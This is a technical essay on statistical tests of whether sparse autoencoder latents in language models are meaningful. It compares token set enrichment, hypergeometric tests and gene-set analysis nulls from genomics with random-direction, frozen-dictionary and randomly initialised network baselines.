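The shapes can reveal an effect that isn't obvious from the top tokens. The function of latent 4467 is unclear from its dashboard, but when Bloom and Lin plotted its weights separately for tokens with and without a leading space, the plots showed that it clearly promotes those without one. They did not set exact boundaries between the classes or count their members. Kurtosis above 3 is also weak evidence of meaning. Token rows differ in length, so even a random direction produces a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

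To identify the tokens that a latent promotes, they compiled eleven sets. Five are based on simple text patterns: tokens that start with a space (33,135), start with a capital letter (16,777), are all capitals (2,775), are all digits (1,691) or are punctuation (529). Four contain verb forms found with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, and the other two come from lists of the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. They computed enrichment scores, plotted them for the 5,000 most skewed latents, and examined some of the highest.

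Latent 89 scored highly in the set test for all-capital tokens. Someone who looked only at the top ten tokens on its dashboard could wrongly conclude that the effect was limited to tokens of two capital letters after a space. The full distribution showed higher weights for many kinds of all-capital token, consistent with the set test.

Latent 5382 had the highest score, for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The tagger had wrongly included " Viking", "Ring" and "String" in this set. The latent did not promote these three tokens, though it probably would have if it responded only to the spelling "ing".

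Latent 18006 appeared to promote two sets of tokens, past participles and past-tense verbs. Most English verbs have the same form for both, such as "walked", and a tagger can't tell which one an isolated token is. The two high scores were therefore not evidence of two effects. Bloom and Lin point out that telling the two sets apart would require verbs with distinct forms, such as "began" and "begun".

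The most misleading result was latent 2896, which scored highly for boys' names but not for girls' names. Boys' names were not the tokens it promoted most. "Mr" also had a raised weight, the ten most negative tokens were mostly related to women, and the latent often activated on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin concluded that it was related to gender but was not a latent for names. It scored highly for boys' names because they were the closest set in the library to whatever the latent represents.

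None of these results has a p-value. Bloom and Lin write that in theory they should compute p-values from a null distribution, but that this level of rigour was not appropriate at such an early stage. They also skipped the usual estimate of the false discovery rate for lack of time, and recommended including it when anyone applies the method at scale. Their plots resemble the Manhattan plots used in genetics, but height comes from the enrichment score instead of a p-value, so it doesn't correspond to a known error rate.

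This was a reasonable choice for a first look at one layer, and Bloom and Lin learned more from the case studies than they would have from a column of p-values. But the choice means that scores can't be compared across sets. If tokens were independent and every step had equal weight, the average score of a meaningless latent would be about 0.06 for the 216 past-tense verbs, 0.02 for the 1,873 "-ing" verbs and 0.008 for the 33,135 tokens with a leading space. Step 5 of GSEA is meant to remove this difference. Bloom and Lin noticed that some sets scored higher than others overall, but doubted that size was the whole explanation, because the 413 base-form verbs did not outscore the other verb sets.

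The plots include only the 5,000 most skewed latents, which are more likely to score highly for some set because they already have some tokens with unusually large weights. Anyone computing p-values for these latents would also have to apply the same filter to the null.

### Four digits in a top ten

A simpler set test needs only the top ten tokens. Suppose that a latent's top ten contains four all-digit tokens. Digits make up 1,691 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, or 3.4%, so a random list of ten would contain 0.34 on average. The probability of k digit tokens in a random list is

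C(1691, k) × C(48566, 10 − k) / C(50257, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and a test based on it is also known as Fisher's exact test. Adding the probabilities for k = 4 to 10 gives 0.00023.

That evidence is weaker than it looks because the dictionary is so large. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents, according to *a peek inside the black box part 1*, an essay that uses the same release of GPT-2 small dictionaries.

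| Digit tokens in the top ten | Chance for one latent | Expected among 24,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.0038 | 94 |
| 4 or more | 0.00023 | 5.6 |
| 5 or more | 0.0000094 | 0.23 |
| 6 or more | 0.00000027 | 0.007 |

Even if every latent were meaningless, about 5.6 of them should have four or more digit tokens among their top ten, so finding one by browsing is not unusual. Finding fifty would suggest that most of them are real, because that is far more than chance would produce, but it would not show which ones.

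Larger sets of tokens need even more caution. The top ten tokens of a meaningless latent have a 1.6% chance of all starting with a space, so about 380 meaningless latents would show this pattern.

All of these figures assume that tokens enter the top ten independently. But similar tokens tend to have similar weights, as the spelling families showed, and number tokens are plausibly such a family. If digit tokens came in groups of four with identical weights, all four tokens in a group would be in the top ten whenever the group reached the top seven places. The chance of four digits would then be about 6% instead of 0.023%, and the dictionary would contain about 1,450 such latents by luck alone. Real digit tokens are much less similar than this, so the true number is between 5.6 and 1,450, and the hypergeometric formula can't narrow that range.

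### Shuffling genes and shuffling samples

Genomics researchers have argued about this problem for two decades. The original GSEA shuffles the labels of tissue samples, which keeps each sample's genes together and so preserves the correlations between genes. With only a few samples there are too few ways to shuffle the labels, so Subramanian and colleagues allow researchers to shuffle genes among the sets instead. They warn that this ignores the correlations and may lead to false positives, but consider it useful for generating hypotheses.

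*Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) objects much more strongly to treating genes as the independent units. A p-value describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment, and biologists repeat an experiment with new people but the same genes. The gene-based calculation also uses the number of genes as its sample size, so it appears to have thousands of observations when there may be only twenty people.

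They tested the consequences in a simulation with 10,000 genes, 20 people in two groups and 100 sets of 100 genes. No gene differed between the groups, so every significant set was a false positive. They varied the correlation between genes within a set and applied the hypergeometric test.

| Correlation within a set | False positives at α = 5% | At α = 0.1% | At α = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0% |
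| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.13% | 0.0012% |
| 0.4 | 8.8% | 2.3% | 0.50% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 7.5% | 3.7% |

Correlation increases false positives only modestly at the usual 5% threshold. At a threshold of one in a million, a correlation of 0.4 produces 5,000 times as many false positives as expected. Corrections for multiple testing use thresholds of about this size, so a stricter correction doesn't fix p-values that are already wrong.

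Later studies mostly support this criticism. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* accepted it and compared only methods that use people as the units. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, found correlations large enough to matter even in genetically identical laboratory animals. Shuffling genes nevertheless became more common. According to Abeysekera and Smyth (2026), in *Pre-ranked GSEA is hugely anticonservative but can be fixed*, most researchers now use a faster version of GSEA that starts from a finished ranking and shuffles genes. They describe it as "spectacularly anti-conservative", meaning its p-values are far too small.

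*Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* (Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict this. It compared ten methods on leukaemia data with shuffled sample labels, and the average false positive rate was controlled at 5% for all of them, including the hypergeometric test. But this is an average at the 5% threshold, where Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation also shows little inflation for weak correlations, and it is weak evidence about thresholds of one in a million.

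Researchers also disagree about which null to test. The competitive null is that genes in the set are no more affected than the other genes. The self-contained null is that no gene in the set is affected at all. Goeman and Bühlmann prefer the self-contained null because it has a clear meaning and fits naturally with shuffling people. Tests of it are also more powerful, but this can be a drawback when most genes differ between the groups. In Geistlinger and colleagues' comparison, every randomly chosen set of more than 50 genes came out significant with two self-contained methods. Several competitive methods often found no significant sets, but competitive methods were generally better at ranking disease-related sets near the top.

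The choice is easier for logit weights, which call for a competitive test. The weights are computed from two matrices with no measurement error, and almost none of them is exactly zero. The self-contained null hypothesis, that a latent has no direct effect on any digit token, is therefore false for practically every latent, including meaningless ones. A competitive test checks whether the latent favours digits over other tokens, which is what a dashboard reader wants to know.

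### Nulls for token sets

A latent's logit weights come from a single decoder direction, so there are no sample labels to shuffle. Token set enrichment therefore resembles the faster version of GSEA that Abeysekera and Smyth criticise, and its obvious null has the same fault.

| Null in genomics | Counterpart for token sets | Treatment of similar tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle genes | Shuffle tokens | Separates them |
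| Shuffle samples | Replace the latent with random directions | Keeps them together |
| Allow for the average correlation | Compute that correlation from the unembedding matrix | Widens the null to compensate |

Random directions are the closest counterpart to shuffled samples, because tokens with similar rows still rank high or low together. A researcher can compute each set's enrichment score for thousands of random directions and then follow steps 4 and 5 of GSEA. The score doesn't depend on the direction's length, since doubling every weight changes neither the ranking nor the relative sizes of the steps in the running sum. The researcher can therefore use the same random directions for every latent in the dictionary.

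The collection of random directions has to be large. Eleven sets and 24,576 latents make 270,336 tests, and 1,000 directions can't give a p-value below about 0.001. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 5%, no result would be significant unless about 5,400 reached that minimum. With 100,000 directions, the minimum p-value is lower and only 55 results would have to reach it.

The third row of the table is the method of Wu and Smyth, called CAMERA. If m values have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is larger than under independence by a factor of

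1 + (m − 1)ρ

The set of digit tokens is so large, at 1,691 tokens, that a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 18 times as large and the standard deviation 4.2 times as large. A digit set whose average weight seems to be 5 standard deviations above the rest is then only 1.2 above, which is unremarkable.

Abeysekera and Smyth offer a version for finished rankings, in which the user supplies ρ or accepts a default. Interpretability researchers don't need the default because they can compute ρ themselves. For uniformly random directions, it is the average cosine between the rows of the set's tokens. They should subtract the mean row before computing the cosines.

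Restricted shuffles are a compromise. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tests whether the vectors that image models produce for words group by category, and it shuffles category labels only among words of similar length. A token test could do the same with length, frequency or the size of the token's row, so that the result can't be due to that property alone. The shuffle would still separate spellings of the same word unless it moved them as a block. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, similarly resamples whole proteins to calculate its uncertainty intervals for enrichment, because the amino acids within one protein are not independent.

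### Corrections in later work

No one appears to have published the FDR-controlled token set test that Bloom and Lin recommended. Liu and Deng continued Bloom and Lin's work on logit weights by measuring how coherent each latent's top tokens are. A language model's blind classifications of the same latents mostly matched theirs, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This supports the claim that the measures detect coherence, but it doesn't show how many random directions would look equally coherent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls the FDR for latents that help predict a task label, not for sets of tokens.

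The nearest equivalent is in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies dictionaries for Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. For each latent, it takes the 20 genes with the highest average activation, compares them with sets from five biological databases using Fisher's exact test, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 5%. This is the digit calculation with a correction for the number of tests. However, the p-values are still calculated as if genes were independent, so the true FDR could be well above 5%.

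*Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) shows how to correct for testing many sets against many entries. It builds a vocabulary of 79,536 entries that each stand for several genes. It applies a Bonferroni correction to the biological terms tested for each entry, then the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule across all entries. After both corrections, 13.3% of entries match a known biological pathway and 3.6% match a known protein complex. The same scheme would suit a dictionary, with token sets in place of biological terms and latents in place of entries. For 24,576 latents, the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are about 11 times stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg ones. Neither rule corrects errors in the individual p-values, which this study also computes from the hypergeometric distribution.

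Requiring a minimum effect size addresses a different problem, effects that are significant but tiny. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) looks for latents that are active in more protein segments from one group than from another, where each segment is cut from a longer protein. Out of 16,384 latents, it keeps only those with an FDR of at most 0.001, a log odds ratio above 1 and activity in at least 5% of the first group. It also discards latents that often peak near the edge of a segment, because they probably respond to the cut. The units are whole segments rather than single amino acids, so the design is closer to shuffling samples than to shuffling genes.

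### Overlapping sets and sets chosen after looking

Even with a good null, a significant set may not be the right description of a latent's effect. Every all-capital token also starts with a capital letter, so a latent like 89 could score highly for both sets while promoting only one. GSEA users check for this by examining the leading edge, the members of a set that appear before the running sum reaches its peak. In a study of cancer cells, Subramanian and colleagues found three high-scoring sets that seemed to represent different signalling pathways. The sets' leading edges of 16, 11 and 13 genes had four genes in common, which pointed to one shared process.

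Software can do part of this automatically. R-universe's *Package* page for fgsea, a widely used GSEA program, lists functions that collapse overlapping results into independent ones. For tokens, the most direct check is to test those in the larger set that are not in the smaller one. If latent 89 promotes capital letters in general, it should promote "Token" as well as "TOKEN". For latent 18006, the check needs irregular verbs, and GPT-2's vocabulary may have too few of them to give a clear answer.

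Choosing the set after looking at the latent is a more serious error. A researcher who notices four numbers in a top ten and then tests the set "digits" will get a small p-value whether or not the latent means anything. If the list had contained four colours, the researcher would have tested "colours" instead. A correction for multiple tests would have to count every set the researcher might have recognised, which nobody can do. Goeman and Bühlmann therefore assume that sets exist before the data and don't depend on them.

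This affects two of Bloom and Lin's proposals for building larger libraries. One is to have a language model examine promoted tokens and name the sets. Testing these sets on the same latents would be circular, though less so on a separately trained dictionary. The other is to take sets from a dictionary trained on GPT-2's token embeddings, which would group tokens whose vectors point in similar directions. These sets avoid the circularity, but their tokens are the most strongly correlated with each other, so they would produce the most false positives if the null distribution came from shuffling tokens.

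Researchers can fairly test an idea that came from browsing by holding back part of a set. Latent 18206 scored highly for the 300 most common girls' names, and by inspecting the tokens it promotes, Bloom and Lin also found " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn", which were not on the list. These extra names are encouraging, but a stricter test would take the next 300 names by popularity, remove spelling variants of the first 300, and compare the latent's enrichment score for the remaining names with the scores of random directions. The researcher would choose these names without looking at the latent's weights, so the choice of names could not explain a high score.

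## Comparing latents with random directions in the same network

Random directions can serve as a baseline for the text on a dashboard as well as for its top tokens. A researcher draws a random vector, finds the passages that activate it most, and shows them to the same readers or labelling models that judged the latents. If they find themes as often for random vectors as for latents, a theme is weak evidence that a latent means anything in particular.

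### Ten sentences from BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for BERT, an older Google model that converts text into vectors instead of continuing it. They passed 624,712 sentences through the model and kept one vector of 768 numbers for each. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, two Wikipedia collections, and online novels.

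For a neuron (here, one of the 768 numbers), they listed the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest values. For a random direction, they listed the ten sentences whose vectors had the largest dot product with it. They also made lists of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators read each list and noted any pattern, without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or drawn at random.

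| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way, but nothing suggests that neurons do better.

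The bottom row shows the risk of relying on one person to read a dashboard. Counted separately, annotators found a pattern in 19 of 58 readings of random sentences, or about a third. Individual annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per list.

The top sentences for neuron 221 depend on the corpus. Those from Quora ask about the meaning of songs, those from one of the Wikipedia collections begin with a date, and those from novels describe someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list would support a confident label, but the three labels would all be different. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

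Random directions in BERT can appear meaningful mainly because BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 topics. Along some random direction, the topic averages have a standard deviation of 1, while sentences on the same topic vary by only 0.2. Ranking sentences along this direction mostly ranks the topics, so the top ten sentences will usually come from one or two topics. A reader will see a pattern even though the direction doesn't represent that topic, and the next topic down the list may be unrelated.

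The sentence vectors from each corpus also occupy their own region of the space, so the winning topic changes with the corpus. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured whether a list's sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the corpus. The two sets of distances overlapped by an average of 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). Complete overlap would score 1, so this supports the explanation only modestly. Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. But they aren't the whole cause, because the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10%.

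Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation. For 1.9% of neuron–token pairs, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four corpora. If the groups were in random order, this would happen less than once in ten million. But this doesn't show that neurons are special, because a random direction slightly aligned with a meaningful one could show the same trend in corpora this large.

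Not every direction produces a coherent list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on a few examples of a concept. They viewed the top-activating examples for the probe directions the same way they did for their SAE latents, and could not interpret any of the directions. The BERT result therefore may not carry over to every model, so a random baseline is worth running for each one.

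### Several corpora and every level of activation

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several corpora. A label based on the first corpus can then be checked on the next, and "questions about songs" would fail on Wikipedia. This helps with the peculiarities of a single corpus, but it is less useful for very rare latents such as latent 20156, the "dashboard" latent, because a second corpus may contain too few occurrences to test the label.

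The other remedy is to read examples from all levels of activation. Latent 37828, labelled "guidance on how to", was active on about 7,700 tokens, so a list of its top ten examples covers about 0.13% of them. Examples from the middle and bottom of the range show whether the label also fits the weaker activations. They would reveal a direction whose top ten examples come from one cluster of similar sentences but whose weaker activations come from all kinds of text.

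Automatic scoring has partly adopted this practice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs. The labelling model receives ten windows of text around the latent's strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to activation. A judge then uses the label to predict whether the latent is active in 14 other windows: two of the strongest, two sampled in proportion to activation and ten chosen at random. Most latents are inactive on most text, so a judge that always answered "inactive" could score 10/14, or about 0.71. A score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that.

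*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measures interpretability without labels. A person or a language model sees a group of excerpts and tries to pick the intruder, the one that does not activate the latent. A random guess is right 20% of the time. The activating excerpts come from different tenths of the latent's activation range. About a third of latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still better than guessing, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable latents.

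These results show that weak activations of SAE latents often follow the same pattern as strong ones. But beating the 20% expected from guessing is too easy a standard, because a reader could also do that for a random direction if nearby texts are alike. Only the same test on random directions would show how far above 20% a reader would score.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

A random direction lacks everything that SAE training provides, including the threshold that keeps a latent silent on most text. A fairer comparison might randomise only part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, does this with dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Unlike Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, the researchers kept the trained language model and compared ordinary SAEs with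 three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts the rest.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

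The researchers trained every SAE on 500 million tokens and compared them on four measures, including the share of activation variance that the SAE reconstructs and an auto-interpretability score. To compute the auto-interpretability score, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from up to 15 top-activating passages, and a second copy used the label to classify 50 active and 50 inactive passages. The active passages in this test covered a range of activation strengths, although the label was written only from top-activating passages.

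The probing test measured how well a classifier could recognise a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from one or five latents. The editing test used the RAVEL benchmark. A successful edit, for example, transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE design called BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents per token:

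| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The abstract reports 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. For interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 with this design. The frozen encoder scored far lower, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7.

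Picking the best baseline for each measure favours the baselines, just as browsing a dictionary favours striking latents. The full results include five baseline versions, because the researchers tried two ways of drawing the random directions for two of the baselines. With two SAE designs and three layers, this gives 30 comparisons with fully trained SAEs for each measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing.

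The soft-frozen decoder accounts for much of the apparent equality. It was significantly worse in two of six probing comparisons and none of six editing comparisons. The baselines with a completely frozen part were significantly worse in 19 of 24 probing comparisons and 20 of 24 editing comparisons. Each comparison used three training runs, which is too few to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods are equal.

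A separate experiment used synthetic data, for which the true directions are known. The researchers created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combined about 20 of them at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on the sums. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all directions were equally common, the BatchTopK design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a simpler design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

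When some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activations in this experiment, so the SAEs missed a much smaller share of the activations than of the directions. The experiment still shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct latents, and rare latents are often the ones that safety researchers care about.

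### What the frozen baselines still learn

The main objection to the frozen baselines is that they are partly trained. The biases, the thresholds and whichever matrix isn't frozen still learn from the data, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Which part of the SAE is frozen matters most for interpretability and probing, because both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the encoder is fully trained, so the good scores show that an SAE can learn sensible activation patterns even when its decoder directions are random. Testing whether random activation patterns also look sensible requires the frozen-encoder baseline, which scores much lower on interpretability.

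The soft-frozen decoder is even further from random. A cosine of 0.8 fixes 0.8², or 64%, of a unit vector's squared length and leaves 36% free. As with the token rows discussed earlier, the free 36% is enough for a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept, which is about 29 times the typical chance value of 0.021 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* defends this baseline with a calculation. A soft-frozen latent can match a concept exactly only if its random starting point has a cosine of at least 0.8 with the concept. The probability that any of 73,728 latents starts that close is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but a latent does not have to match a concept exactly to be useful. The best of 73,728 random starting points should have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given concept, and training within the limit can raise this to about 0.67. That is close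 to the average cosine of 0.674 between trained single-token latents and their tokens' embeddings in the study described earlier.

The researchers also tried two stricter limits, which answer the objection better. Raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the variance explained from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. At 0.95, only about 10% of a decoder direction's squared length is free to change. Editing therefore still works when the decoder directions are mostly random, although they can still reach an alignment 15 times the typical chance value, and the encoder is still trained.

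The editing results are also less general than the abstract suggests. Shi and colleagues note that fully trained and restricted SAEs all score close to 0.5 at the other two layers, which makes layer 12 the informative case. The score is the average of two parts, whether the intended fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first and pass the second, so it would score about 0.5.

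A different causal test does separate trained from random decoders. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes this task. The test measures whether changing a few latents can reproduce the effect of replacing the activation with one from a different sentence. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE with a frozen random decoder does markedly worse on this test than trained SAEs.

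In one cited audit, automated interpretability had a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.8. The comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 used a single training run, so it is weak evidence for either a real difference or equality.

An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* stated that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised paper concludes more cautiously that standard measures are not enough to establish that latents are meaningful, and describes this as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment on SAEs themselves. The evidence supports the revised conclusion much better.

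The frozen decoder is especially relevant to dashboards because none of the four measures uses logit weights. When the decoder's directions are uniformly random, a latent's page can show activating text with a clear theme, but its top tokens will be those of a random direction and unrelated to that theme. Agreement between the text and the top tokens is therefore evidence that training shaped the decoder direction, while a high auto-interpretability score alone is not. The "dashboard" latent has this agreement, although Gemma 2's shared input and output matrix could also produce it.

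### Random directions for an automatic labeller

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) predicted the outcomes of clinical trials from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the trials' written plans. Shen compared 65,536 SAE latents with an untrained dictionary of the same number of random directions, and with the 4,096 individual numbers of the activation vector, which Shen calls neurons. To make the random directions sparse, Shen kept only the 24 largest activations at each token, the same as for the SAE.

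A classifier selected the latents, neurons or random directions that helped predict an outcome. A language model then named each one from six passages that strongly activated it and six that did not activate it. In a separate call, the model had to use only the name to tell ten active passages from ten inactive ones. A name passed if the correlation between the model's answers and the correct answers was at least 0.7. A harder version of the test also used weakly active passages.

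| Outcome and test | SAE latents | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion, standard | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Trial completion, harder | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Sample size, standard | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Sample size, harder | 16% | 7% | 7% |

In the standard test for trial completion, the difference between latents and random directions had a p-value of about 0.0000004. The latents' advantage grew from about twofold in that test to sixfold in the harder one, so the weak activations seem to matter. But for sample size, the other outcome, the advantage stayed slightly above twofold, and the p-value in the harder test was 0.03.

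Part of the advantage comes from how Shen chose the latents. The latents in this comparison are the ones the main classifier could use, and they had all already passed a naming test with the same threshold of 0.7. The random directions were not screened this way. Of the 11,082 latents that received names for the main vocabulary, 1,772, or 16%, passed the first test. That is lower than the 20% of random directions that later passed the standard test, although the passages differed and the rates aren't directly comparable. More than half of the trial-completion latents failed the second time, when the model wrote new names and tested them on new passages.

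Even taken at face value, the results leave many labels in doubt. Dividing the share of random directions that pass by the share of latents that pass estimates the false discovery rate, as in GSEA. The estimate is 43% (20/46) for the standard test and 16% (4/25) for the harder one. The label of a random direction that passes, a "false discovery" in this sense, does predict when that direction is active, but this isn't evidence that the direction is one of the network's own units.

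Shen's comparison with human annotations avoids the screening problem. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse, in the entry criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen found the latent that detected it best in half of the trials and scored that latent on the other half. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, exceeded 0.5 for 58 attributes with SAE latents, 19 with random directions and 5 with neurons. This is the strongest evidence here that training a dictionary produces more meaningful directions. It also shows that searching 65,536 random directions will find fairly good detectors for some human concepts.

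### Tasks that don't need trained latents

Good predictions are much weaker evidence than good names that latents are meaningful. Shen's classifier for trial completion was 64.8% accurate with SAE latents and 62.9% accurate with random directions (averaged over completed and terminated trials), a difference well within the margin of error. Many random directions together preserve much of the information in an activation vector, and a classifier can combine them even if no single direction is meaningful.

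*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reaches a similar result. It uses SAE activations to distinguish the effect of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) from normal variation between training runs. An encoder of 32,768 random directions with about the same sparsity detected the effect just as clearly. The paper concludes that the detection is not evidence about trained latents, and that this control cannot confirm its names for the latents that changed. The researchers tried only one random dictionary, but its success is enough to show that trained latents weren't needed to detect the effect.

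On another task, trained latents did better than random directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches corresponding items, such as terms in different biomedical vocabularies, by comparing their active latents and giving more weight to rare ones. The researchers decided in advance what result would count against the SAE, then replaced its encoder with 131,072 random directions. On the biomedical tasks, the SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The random encoder matched the SAE's average number of active latents but not its distribution, and 11% of the random directions never activated on the sample used to set the threshold. This mismatch could explain some of the gap.

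### Choosing a fair random direction

Random directions can also be too weak a baseline, or the wrong one. Adding a uniformly random vector to a model's activations may push them into a region that normal text never reaches, which could make predictions worse for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises this problem for latents that seem to suppress personal information. In some of its tests, random directions disrupted predictions more than the chosen latents did.

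Its solution is to borrow directions from the same dictionary. For each chosen latent f, the researchers sample 20 other latents that are not permanently inactive. At each token t they measure the size of f's contribution, which is the length of its activation times its decoder direction:

m_t = ‖z_t[f] · W_dec[f]‖

They then add a vector of length α·m_t in the direction of the other latent, where α sets the strength of the intervention. The position and size of the change match the original experiment, and only the direction differs.

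According to the paper, decoder directions lie among the model's real activations by construction, unlike uniformly random directions. This is true only to the extent that training has moved the decoder directions away from their random starting points, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives some reason to check that it has. Borrowed directions can also be related to the concept being tested, since a dictionary may have several latents for names or addresses. If one of the 20 borrowed directions has as strong an effect as the chosen latent, a researcher should look at what its latent does before concluding that the original effect was noise.

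## Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one

Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one can show how much of a latent's apparent meaning depends on training. The random network has learned nothing, so any theme among its latents must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. Random directions and partly frozen dictionaries can't show this because both leave the language model's learned weights in place.

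### Five versions of Pythia

The largest study of this kind is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Its original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the revised one limits the claim to the metrics researchers use to judge SAEs. The study covers Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, kept 32 of them active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens.

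The researchers trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | Layers | Token vectors at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, as above | Random, one fixed vector per token |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before training | Random, one fixed vector per token |
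| Noise control | Learned | New random vector at every occurrence of a token |

They then drew 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a label for each. To score a label, they marked some tokens in passages and asked the same model whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

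In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. In smaller models, the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Whole-passage scoring, where the model has to identify which passages contain an activating token, gave similar results. Training the SAEs for longer, on a billion tokens, also gave similar results in the models where the researchers tried it, which were only some of them.

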